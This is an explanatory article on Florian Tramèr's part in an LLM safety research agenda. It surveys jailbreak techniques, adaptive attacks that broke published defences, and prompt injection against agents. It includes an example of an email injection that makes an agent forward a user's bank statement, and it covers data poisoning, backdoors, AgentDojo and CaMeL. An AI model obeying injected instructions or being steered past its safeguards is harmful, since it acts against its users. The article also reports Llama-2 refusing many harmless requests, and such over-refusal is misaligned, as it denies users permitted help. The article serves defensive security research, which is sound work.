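# Florian Tramèr's role in "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models"

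## The agenda paper and what Tramèr contributed to it

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) describes 18 unsolved problems that stand in the way of showing that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are safe and do what their makers intend. The paper is a research agenda, so it gives the background to each problem and then poses questions for others to work on. Usman Anwar, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, led the project under his supervisor David Krueger. They and 40 coauthors posted the paper in April 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

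Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist who leads a group on the security and privacy of machine learning at ETH Zurich, is one of the paper's coauthors. A symbol beside his name marks an "advisory role". Neither he nor his coauthors appear to have said publicly what he advised on, so any account of his part has to rely on indirect evidence: the author marks, his students who also worked on the paper, and the paper's citations of his research.

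### How a language model comes about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from a large amount of text to predict and produce text. Its training has at least three stages. In pretraining, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens before it). Developers gather most of the text from the internet, and nobody has to label it.

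Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good answers, which teaches a text predictor to follow instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores match those choices. The usual version models the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. Developers then train the LLM to produce answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for moving too far from its behavior before RLHF. They also use these later stages for safety finetuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

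None of this removes what a model learned in pretraining. On the agenda's companion website, the authors attribute the problems with pretrained models mainly to the training text. A model that learns to imitate enormous datasets also learns to imitate their undesirable parts, and the datasets are too big to check by hand. Krueger and Anwar, announcing the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, added that present finetuning methods do more to hide harmful capabilities than to delete them. If that is right, a chatbot's refusal is weak evidence about what the model could do for someone who got around it.

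### Alignment, safety and assurance

Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends. They take that human to be the developer, so a model that obeys its user against the developer's wishes is not aligned in their sense. An aligned model can still fail because it isn't capable enough, and it can be dangerous if the developer's intentions are bad.

A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Safety therefore depends on how people deploy and use the system as well as on the properties of the model. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned: scientific understanding of it, tests of its behaviour, explanations of its internal processing, or proof that the developer followed responsible practices.

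Anwar and colleagues say that their definition of safety does not consider intentional harm, which seems slightly at odds with devoting two whole challenges to attackers. Their reply, as far as they give one, is that attacks help researchers find deeper problems in a model or its safety training. They think a model's weakness against hostile inputs is typically a symptom of such problems, though it also sometimes lets malicious people misuse the model. On this view, an attack is relevant to assurance even if nobody fears the particular attacker.

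### Eighteen challenges and 214 questions

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge "foundational" if it would be very difficult to assure safety and alignment without overcoming it. Among these, they favoured challenges that were not speculative, were ready for research, and were relevant to harms from current or forthcoming models.

Seven of the 18 concern scientific understanding:

- how models learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning)
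- how to measure what models can do
- how their abilities change with scale
- how they reason
- what risks come with agents, LLMs that can act through tools such as email, a browser or code
- what happens when several agents interact
- how much performance has to be given up for safety

Six of the challenges concern methods of development and deployment. Four of these are the failings of pretraining, finetuning, evaluation, and the tools for explaining model behavior, and the other two are the security problems. The last five challenges are sociotechnical problems that technical work alone cannot settle: whose values a model should encode, malicious use, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption, and governance.

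The 214 numbered questions range from how to discover the abstractions a neural network has already formed (number 98) to who owns the data that an LLM creates (number 211). Each is meant to be about enough work for a doctoral dissertation. The intended readers are junior researchers and people new to the area, and Krueger and Anwar write that they had a first-year PhD student in mind. The main text is about 100 pages long, but readers can take the challenges in any order.

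Anwar and colleagues also describe the work as partly a rebuttal to the feeling that machine learning research with any impact now needs resources that universities do not have. Security research supports their argument fairly well, since an outsider can attack a model that a company has paid to train, but less well when the attack has to happen during pretraining.

Sections 3.5 and 3.6 cover the security problems and contain 17 of the paper's 214 questions. Section 3.5 (questions 115 to 125) deals with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a user past limits set by the model's maker, and prompt injections, which are inputs that override the instructions of an application built on the model. Section 3.6 (questions 126 to 131) deals with data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a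 secret trigger switches on.

"Foundational Challenges" does not claim to be exhaustive. It leaves out speculative challenges and refers readers elsewhere for them, including to an earlier agenda on existential safety that Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch. It also excludes systems other than LLMs and several established lines of work, such as the theory of what an agent is and the design of provably safe AI systems. It classes 13 of its 18 challenges as fully technical and describes its treatment of social questions as limited, although the other five challenges contain 83 of its questions. It acknowledges a bias towards the United States, Europe and China in its discussion of governance. It also predicts that parts of the agenda will become outdated, because progress in LLMs might solve some problems as a side effect and make others worse.

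The ban on speculation costs the security sections almost nothing. Anyone who doubts that a jailbreak works can try it.

### The evidence on Tramèr's role

Tramèr took his doctorate at Stanford, on the security of machine learning, before he started his group in Zurich. He studies how machine learning systems fail in the worst case. The usual measure of a machine learning system is its average score on a set of test examples. A security researcher assumes an opponent who deliberately chooses the input, or some of the training data, and asks what is the most damage that opponent could do. A classifier that is right about 99 photographs in 100 does badly by this standard if somebody can reliably produce photographs it gets wrong. Tramèr also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, the review of AI risks chaired by Yoshua Bengio, another of the agenda's advisers. The report's first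 full edition came out in January 2025.

Both posted versions of the paper list Tramèr in an "advisory role", as one of 16 advisers among the 42 authors. Fourteen others are marked for "major contribution". Anwar and colleagues do not define either term or state who wrote what. The list of other advisers does little to narrow down what Tramèr did. It includes Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, Alan Chan and Markus Anderljung, who work on AI governance, and Krueger, the last author and Anwar's supervisor. "Advisory role" therefore covers at least one person who was involved from beginning to end, and may also cover people who commented on a few pages.

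Krueger and Anwar write that the project was Anwar's idea and that, besides leading it, he did much of the research and a good deal of the writing and editing. They do not single out Tramèr. They also call jailbreaking a popular topic but find it unclear how useful most of the research on it is, and they consider data poisoning equally alarming and badly neglected. They warn that the post is theirs alone and may not reflect what the other authors think, so Tramèr's coauthorship of the paper does not show that he shares either opinion.

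Two of the 14 major contributors, Javier Rando and Daniel Paleka, were doctoral students in Tramèr's group, and the three are the only authors from ETH Zurich. Rando had just written two papers with Tramèr on backdoors in LLMs, and Paleka had worked with Tramèr on the poisoning of web data. A natural guess is that the two students drafted much of the security material and their supervisor read it.

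This is still a guess, because other authors could have written the same pages. Stephen Casper, another major contributor, had published on jailbreaks and on automated searches for harmful outputs, and Lauro Langosco had published with Krueger on detecting backdoors. Sections 3.5 and 3.6 cite all of this work.

### What the citations add

Sections 3.5 and 3.6 cite roughly 90 different works, and Tramèr is an author of six. Three are in the section on jailbreaks and prompt injection:

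- a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to beat
- a 2023 paper on whether aligned models withstand hostile inputs
- a 2022 paper on why filters against verbatim copying give a false sense of privacy

The section on poisoning cites a 2023 paper on poisoning the web data that models train on, the 2023 paper by Rando and Tramèr on poisoning human feedback, and a 2024 report on a competition to find backdoors. The reference list includes at least five more of Tramèr's papers.

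Although these numbers are equal, the poisoning section depends more heavily on his work. It is shorter, citing about 30 works compared with about 60 in the other section, and Anwar and colleagues base some of its main claims on his results. They cite the web-data paper as evidence that poisoning a large training set is affordable. They use the paper by Rando and Tramèr twice, to compare how vulnerable different training stages are and to ask whether larger models are easier to poison.

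The number of citations to Tramèr's work is decent evidence that his research shaped how the agenda poses its security problems, but poor evidence that he wrote the text. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who often writes with Tramèr, coauthored eight of the works cited in the same two sections, four of them with Tramèr, yet he is not an author of the agenda. Anwar and colleagues thank him, among others, for discussion and feedback on the idea and the early outlines. Anybody writing about attacks on machine learning in early 2024 would have cited both men.

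Privacy, the other half of Tramèr's field, offers a rough check on this. LLMs memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word, including personal details. Tramèr co-authored a 2023 paper, led by Milad Nasr, on extracting such text at scale from models already in public use. If he had steered the agenda towards his own interests, memorisation would have been an obvious candidate for a separate challenge.

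Memorisation does not have its own section in the paper. Privacy has a single subsection, 4.3.4, "Contextual Privacy Preservation", the last of four on untrustworthy systems, after bias, uneven performance and overreliance. Contextual privacy is a somewhat different problem from memorisation, because it can be violated even if the model has memorised nothing. It concerns whether information passes between people in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it. For example, an assistant that learns of an illness while booking a medical appointment should not mention it in an email to the patient's employer.

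In the security sections, Anwar and colleagues use research on memorisation mostly as a source of tools. For example, they cite the paper on verbatim copying to show that output filters are a brittle way to keep an application's hidden instructions from leaking. They also borrow the privacy canary, a made-up string that researchers plant in training data to see whether a model will memorise it, and propose that developers plant harmless poison in the same way to learn how easily a real poisoning attack would work. The Nasr paper appears in the reference list among works on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something.

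Leaks of training data are safety failures under the definition in "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models", whether or not they are also alignment failures. A chatbot that recites a stranger's phone number has done harm that was both unplanned and undesirable.

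## Jailbreaks and the difficulty of measuring robustness

### How a jailbreak gets past a refusal

Safety finetuning seems mostly to leave harmful knowledge in place, so a jailbreak only has to keep the model from refusing. Anwar and colleagues sort successful jailbreaks into three families. Some exploit gaps in what safety finetuning covers. Developers finetune on a much narrower range of text than the model saw in pretraining, so the model may understand a request in a rare language or an encoding without recognising it as one to refuse. Others use persuasion and role-play, which Anwar and colleagues call "model psychology". The user gives the model a persona or tries a pretext that works on people. The rest come from automated search, in which a program repeatedly alters a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. Prompts found by search tend to be gibberish,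 unlike the other kinds, which people can read. Question 117 is whether resistance to one family gives any resistance to the others, and why a prompt that works on one model often works on another.

Programs that search for jailbreaks need a score to optimize, and the harmfulness of an answer is hard to score. Most therefore raise the probability that the model begins by agreeing, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Anwar and colleagues suspect that finetuning mainly changes the first few words of an answer, after which the finetuned model behaves much like the original. They ask whether a model can learn to stop after it has started to comply, for example by training on conversations in which it begins to help and then refuses (question 121), and whether attackers could optimize for a better target than the opening words (question 122).

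### From images to text

Researchers first studied this kind of search on image classifiers, where it is easy. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph with faint added noise, that somebody has altered to make a neural network err. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

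x_new = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

Here L is the network's error on the correct label and α is the step size. Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from the original image. The usual limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

A defence can look strong only because it disrupts the gradients that attacks rely on. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from the main machine learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which almost nobody did in 2017, but all 13 defences were still much weaker than reported.

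One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the network's output jump, so the gradient at any single point is useless. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

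Another defence, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if the network's scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, even with noise added, and the defence detected none of them. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

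A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list, with no values in between. An attacker who has the model's weights can still compute a gradient, but it usually points to a spot between tokens. Trying every possible prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different strings of 20 tokens.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr, Tramèr and colleagues tested two leading text attacks, allowing each up to 30 tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, a chatbot finetuned to avoid such output, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time.

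Vicuna's good result could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were poor. To test this, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older and easier target, for which brute force had already found a working prompt. The better attack solved only 11% of these, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Vicuna's result was therefore almost no evidence that the model was robust.

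They then attacked four systems that accept both pictures and text by altering the picture, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack could do the same to text-only models. About a month later, Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a text search guided by gradients. It jailbroke several aligned chatbots but needed about 256,000 queries for a single 20-token string.

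### What the agenda asked for

In early 2024, Anwar and colleagues judged that white-box attacks on LLMs, in which the attacker can see inside the model, were slow, unreliable and no better than attacks made without that access. In Question 116 they ask for better white-box attacks, because researchers cannot use a weak attack to distinguish a good defence from a bad one.

"Foundational Challenges" also calls for standard tests (question 115). At the time, nobody could compare success rates between studies, because one group would count any answer that opened with a set phrase as a successful jailbreak, another would train a classifier to decide, and a third would read the answers by hand.

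A developer might also leave the model's weakness unfixed and build protections around it. Anwar and colleagues mention two that take little compute: a program that paraphrases each prompt, and a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. In late 2023, both hindered gradient-based attacks. Anwar and colleagues considered the matter unsettled, and in the second half of question 120 they ask for adaptive attacks on such systems.

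Questions 118 and 119 concern images and other non-text inputs. Anwar and colleagues saw little reason for optimism, because robustness in computer vision was unsolved after years of work. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), there is still no defence against image attacks that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which Tramèr also coauthored, came out in the same month as the agenda and partly answers question 115. It includes 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on matching topics, a public store of jailbreak prompts and a leaderboard. To choose an automatic judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts. They adopted the open model Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 56% for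 a judge that looked for set phrases.

Their results show how much a verdict depends on the choice of attack. Against Meta's Llama-2, three of their four attacks succeeded 0%, 0% and 3% of the time. The fourth, a hand-tuned prompt template combined with random search, succeeded 90% of the time. A developer who had stopped after three attacks would have reported a nearly unbreakable model. (Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, so some of its caution was plain unhelpfulness.)

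Tests of the perplexity filter answered part of question 117 fairly clearly. The filter cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but a hand-written jailbreak still worked 90% of the time because ordinary English is not improbable enough to be filtered out. Even these figures may overstate how well the defences work, because Chao and colleagues reused prompts made for undefended models. They warn that this gives only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could do.

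### What a 95% block rate is worth

Suppose a defence stops 95% of attempts and an attacker makes 50. If the attempts are independent and each has the same 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. To keep that chance below 5%, the defence would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

Real attempts are seldom independent. JailbreakBench sets its models to give their most probable answer every time, so 50 identical tries there carry the same 5% risk as one. Variations on a single trick also tend to fail together. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has better odds on later tries, and an attacker who copies a prompt that has worked elsewhere may need only one try. The true risk could be well below 92% or close to 100%, depending on the attacker.

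### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did for LLMs roughly what the 2020 paper had done for image classifiers. Tramèr is on record as one of three people who proposed its experiments with human attackers and one of three who wrote the first draft.

Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks run in a loop that proposes prompts, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising prompts and updates how it proposes new ones. One version uses gradients, another trains an LLM to write attacks, and a third evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. For each defence, they picked the version they thought most likely to beat it. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat defences by hand.

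| Approach | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or reworded instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
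| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers because the tests followed each designer's own procedure.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defences against prompt injection, so the paper is evidence about how researchers evaluate defences in general more than about jailbreaks in particular. Its attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the search against the filters received each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary chatbot user never sees. Nasr and colleagues defend giving attackers this access on the usual security principle that a defence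 should hold against an opponent who knows how it works. The human results further weaken the objection that the attackers had too much access, since people with only limited feedback collectively broke every scenario in a selected comparison, while the automated search broke 69%.

This gives Anwar and colleagues half of what they wanted from question 120, because the attacks are effective but not especially efficient. Question 116 remains open, because Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommend working directly with words. They did soften the 2020 conclusion, since general methods broke most of the defences after some tuning, although human attackers remained better.

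### An error in the group's own attack

Attackers make mistakes too, and Tramèr's group made an instructive one. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed an image classifier that processes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that cut the classifier's accuracy almost to zero.

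*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the error in the attack, which ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255, which would be visible to anybody. Zhang confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

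For the corrected version, the group worked with researchers who had been evaluating the same defence separately. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, kept every change within the limit and reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. Their main technique was to build the attack on a copy of the classifier that averaged the layers' predictions, because the defence's method of combining them hid the gradient.

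The claim of near-zero accuracy was therefore wrong, but the charge that the designers had overstated their defence still held. Fort disagreed in part, citing a result that he called preliminary, in which a stronger version of the model scored more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He also found that some successful attacks fooled people. Most of a lecture audience mistook an altered picture of a house for a road, as the model did. This is a fair point about what should count as an error, but it rests on two pictures and a short list of possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found other successful attacks that look like nothing in particular.

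Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program. This works because the images must meet a numerical limit. Jailbreaks have no such limit, and deciding whether an answer is harmful enough to count requires judgement.

### Can anyone measure progress?

Anwar and colleagues describe robustness as "an ongoing process of continuous improvement", in which better attacks and better defences both strengthen the system. Ten months later, Tramèr and Rando, who both co-wrote the agenda, took a gloomier view in a position paper with Zhang and Carlini. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) warns that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress.

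"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" argues mostly by comparing jailbreaks with image attacks. An image attack has a clear goal and a fixed limit on how much the image can change, and a program can usually find strong attacks. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, people write the best ones, and another LLM often judges whether they succeed. A defence that used that same LLM as its filter would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat an old test on the same system.

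Rando and colleagues respond to the objection that newer models are harder to jailbreak. They accept that average-case robustness may be improving but say that worst-case robustness has barely changed. The results of 2020 and 2025 support them, since in both years researchers reported strong defences that they mostly had not tested hard enough.

One measure that has changed is the time skilled attackers need to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute's testers still jailbroke every system they tried.

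Nasr and colleagues chose to test only whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the resources required, so both sets of findings can be true. For a company trying to deter casual misuse, seven hours is a gain over ten minutes. But seven hours is only how long one team needed with the methods it had, and a better method could suddenly shorten it. Anwar and colleagues seem right that defences can improve, but Rando and colleagues also seem right that nobody knows how much of the improvement would survive a better attacker.

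### An alignment problem or a security problem?

Anwar and colleagues think weak robustness is a symptom of deeper problems in a model or its safety training. If they are right, jailbreaks are at least partly an alignment problem. Jailbreaks in rare languages fit this view well, because they suggest that the model learned to refuse certain phrasings rather than to avoid the harm itself.

That explanation fits gibberish prompts less well, because similar attacks work on image classifiers, which have no meaningful intentions. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat jailbreaks as the same problem the field had already studied for a decade. On this view, jailbreaks would be a general weakness of neural networks that matters more in a chatbot.

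The way safeguards have improved also suggests that resistance to jailbreaks is a matter of security. Davies attributes the gains to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges, and finds only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. His team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A model that had fully adopted its developer's aims would presumably resist harmful requests more evenly.

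Adding a classifier around a model can make the whole system safer without changing the model. Jailbreaks are probably best treated as a security problem when deciding whether to release a product, and as evidence about alignment when assessing what training has achieved. If these two questions are confused, a good filter can hide bad training. Anwar and colleagues allow for this when they say that defences may eliminate the underlying problems "or conceal" them.

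### Deployed safeguards in 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. Until then, the institute had measured how many hours experts needed to produce them.

In July, the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. This wide gap between models of the same generation fits Davies's view that robustness depends on how much a developer chooses to invest.

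The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that for the two models that broke, most of the jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one of five areas of misuse. When experts guided how the program combined techniques, it found substantially more jailbreaks that worked in at least three areas.

FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard under which no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of the kinds it tested should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers could meet it with publicly described defences that several of them already use. The standard is more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for certifying strong ones. Two models held up against the attacks FAR.AI tried, and Nasr and colleagues think no test of this kind can establish more than that.

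## Prompt injection and the security of agents

### One stream of text

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user may be the victim rather than the attacker. Section 3.5.7 of the agenda traces the problem to the way an LLM takes in text. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any document the model has to read all arrive as one sequence of tokens, and each token can influence everything the model writes afterwards. Developers label the parts, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training can make a model more likely to follow one part than another, but no mechanism forces it to do so.

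Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The model writes a tool call, a line of structured text that the surrounding software treats as a command to fetch the messages. The software fetches them and adds them to the model's input. In one message, a stranger has written that the assistant must first forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. The model's input already contains several instructions, and the model may well treat this as another and write a second tool call that sends the statement. The software carries out that call with the user's own permissions, because it cannot distinguish a call that the user wanted from one that a stranger caused. The user gets a summary and may never notice that the statement was sent.

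Anwar and colleagues pose three questions about this flaw. Question 123 is how to stop system prompts from leaking, since a user can often get a model to repeat its hidden instructions just by asking. Question 124 is how to ensure that the system prompt overrides everything else, and whether "privilege levels" could limit what an instruction planted in data can do. Question 125 is which attacks could hijack applications, especially agents, and how much adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) would help. The first half of question 120, whether developers can build a secure system around a model that is not robust, is also relevant.

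Anwar and colleagues discuss two remedies and have doubts about both. In one, a developer could tag instructions and data differently and train the model never to obey anything that follows a data tag. They were not sure that this training would generalise reliably, and they were right to worry, because StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, works in roughly this way.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the other remedy in 2023, which was to split the agent into two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives third-party text. A quarantined model processes that text without access to tools and stores its results in variables, which the planner can pass along without reading. Anwar and colleagues found it unclear how well this would work in practice and how much it would reduce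 performance.

### AgentDojo

Two months after the agenda, Tramèr's group published *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which provides a way to measure both things. It has 97 tasks for agents in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It also has 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each goal with every task in the same setting gives 629 security test cases. In each case, the attacker's instruction is in something the agent reads while doing the task, such as an email or a web page.

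AgentDojo has three scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Ordinary code computes the scores from the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts, because an LLM judge might be hijacked by the same injection as the agent.

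In the first tests, in 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.7% of cases when the planted message correctly named the user and the model. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weak models also failed at the attacker's task. One defence, a tool filter, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The model chooses the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted text, and the software disables the rest. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to answer an email needs a tool for sending email, which an attacker can also use.

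These numbers are now out of date. In *The Same Zero* (2026), four of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded only 4.3% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek model in the banking setting, though the four did not include the strongest attack from 2024. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the injections based on which ones worked. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but rewriting the attacks raised their success rate to 28.0%. Agents were most vulnerable when the user told them to do whatever a document said.

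### How CaMeL works

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Tramèr and eight coauthors, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned Willison's proposal into a working system called CaMeL. They also fixed a vulnerability in the proposal, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For example, a user might want to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, so an injection there cannot add a step to the plan. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and the injection can make it return the attacker's instead. The plan then runs unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

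CaMeL works as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model does not see the contents of emails or files, so nothing in them can add a line to the program.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model, which has no tools. The program can require an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
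4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to each value. These are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from it inherits them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

For the email summary, the program could be as short as this:

```
messages = get_todays_email()
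summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The stranger's message cannot make the agent send the bank statement, because no line of the program fetches the statement or sends anything. If the user had asked the agent to find Bob's address in an email and write to him, the program would contain a line that sends a message. The address would be tagged as coming from an email, and unless the policy already listed it as trusted, the interpreter would ask the user to confirm before sending.

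*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data may influence which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot create a new one. The second is that the policy applies to the data going into every tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the first part in a formal model of two-model agents, where an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

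### What the guarantee costs

Sources differ on the share of AgentDojo tasks CaMeL solves with its guarantees in force. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives 77%, seven percentage points below the 84% it gives for an undefended agent. The lower figure seems to come from the first version of the CaMeL paper, posted in March 2025, and the higher one from a later revision.

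Other researchers have found much larger drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That test ran the released code through an adapter, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is too large to ignore. CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent. The ratio is higher with small models, for which *CapLite* (2026) reports 93,700 tokens per episode compared with 28,000. In the same tests, 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL.

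One way an attack can get past a system with a security guarantee is through a user request that hands control to a document. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL ran without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so the attacker didn't need to change the program. CaMeL's designers excluded a similar case, in which a document specifies a payment, from the attacks they meant to stop.

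The results of the same tests depended heavily on the policies. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks on one model succeeded without them. Every attack failed when the policies were in place, but usefulness collapsed. Somebody has to write and update these policies, and Willison admits he is nervous about giving ordinary users that job. He also worries that people who get too many approval requests will start approving them without thinking. Even a careful policy can check the wrong thing. Singh and Srinivasa tested a different system that approved requests by destination, and it sent a secret to an approved address along with a legitimate report.

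### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so it does not protect a user who pastes in text containing a hidden instruction. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also point out that CaMeL does not inspect the text it shows the user. In the email case, the stranger could still make the summary omit an important message or recommend a fraudulent phone number.

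Information can leak without appearing in any message. If a program fetches a web page once for every item in a private list, the owner of the page can count the items. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a similar example, where the branch a program takes reveals one fact about the user's notes even though each piece of data is tagged correctly.

The guarantee also fails when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to get a summary of job applicants from a database agent and have a third agent send it to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction that someone had planted in the database, so the agent also sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues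 propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels, so ordinary attacks can exploit the weakness in CaMeL but seldom do.

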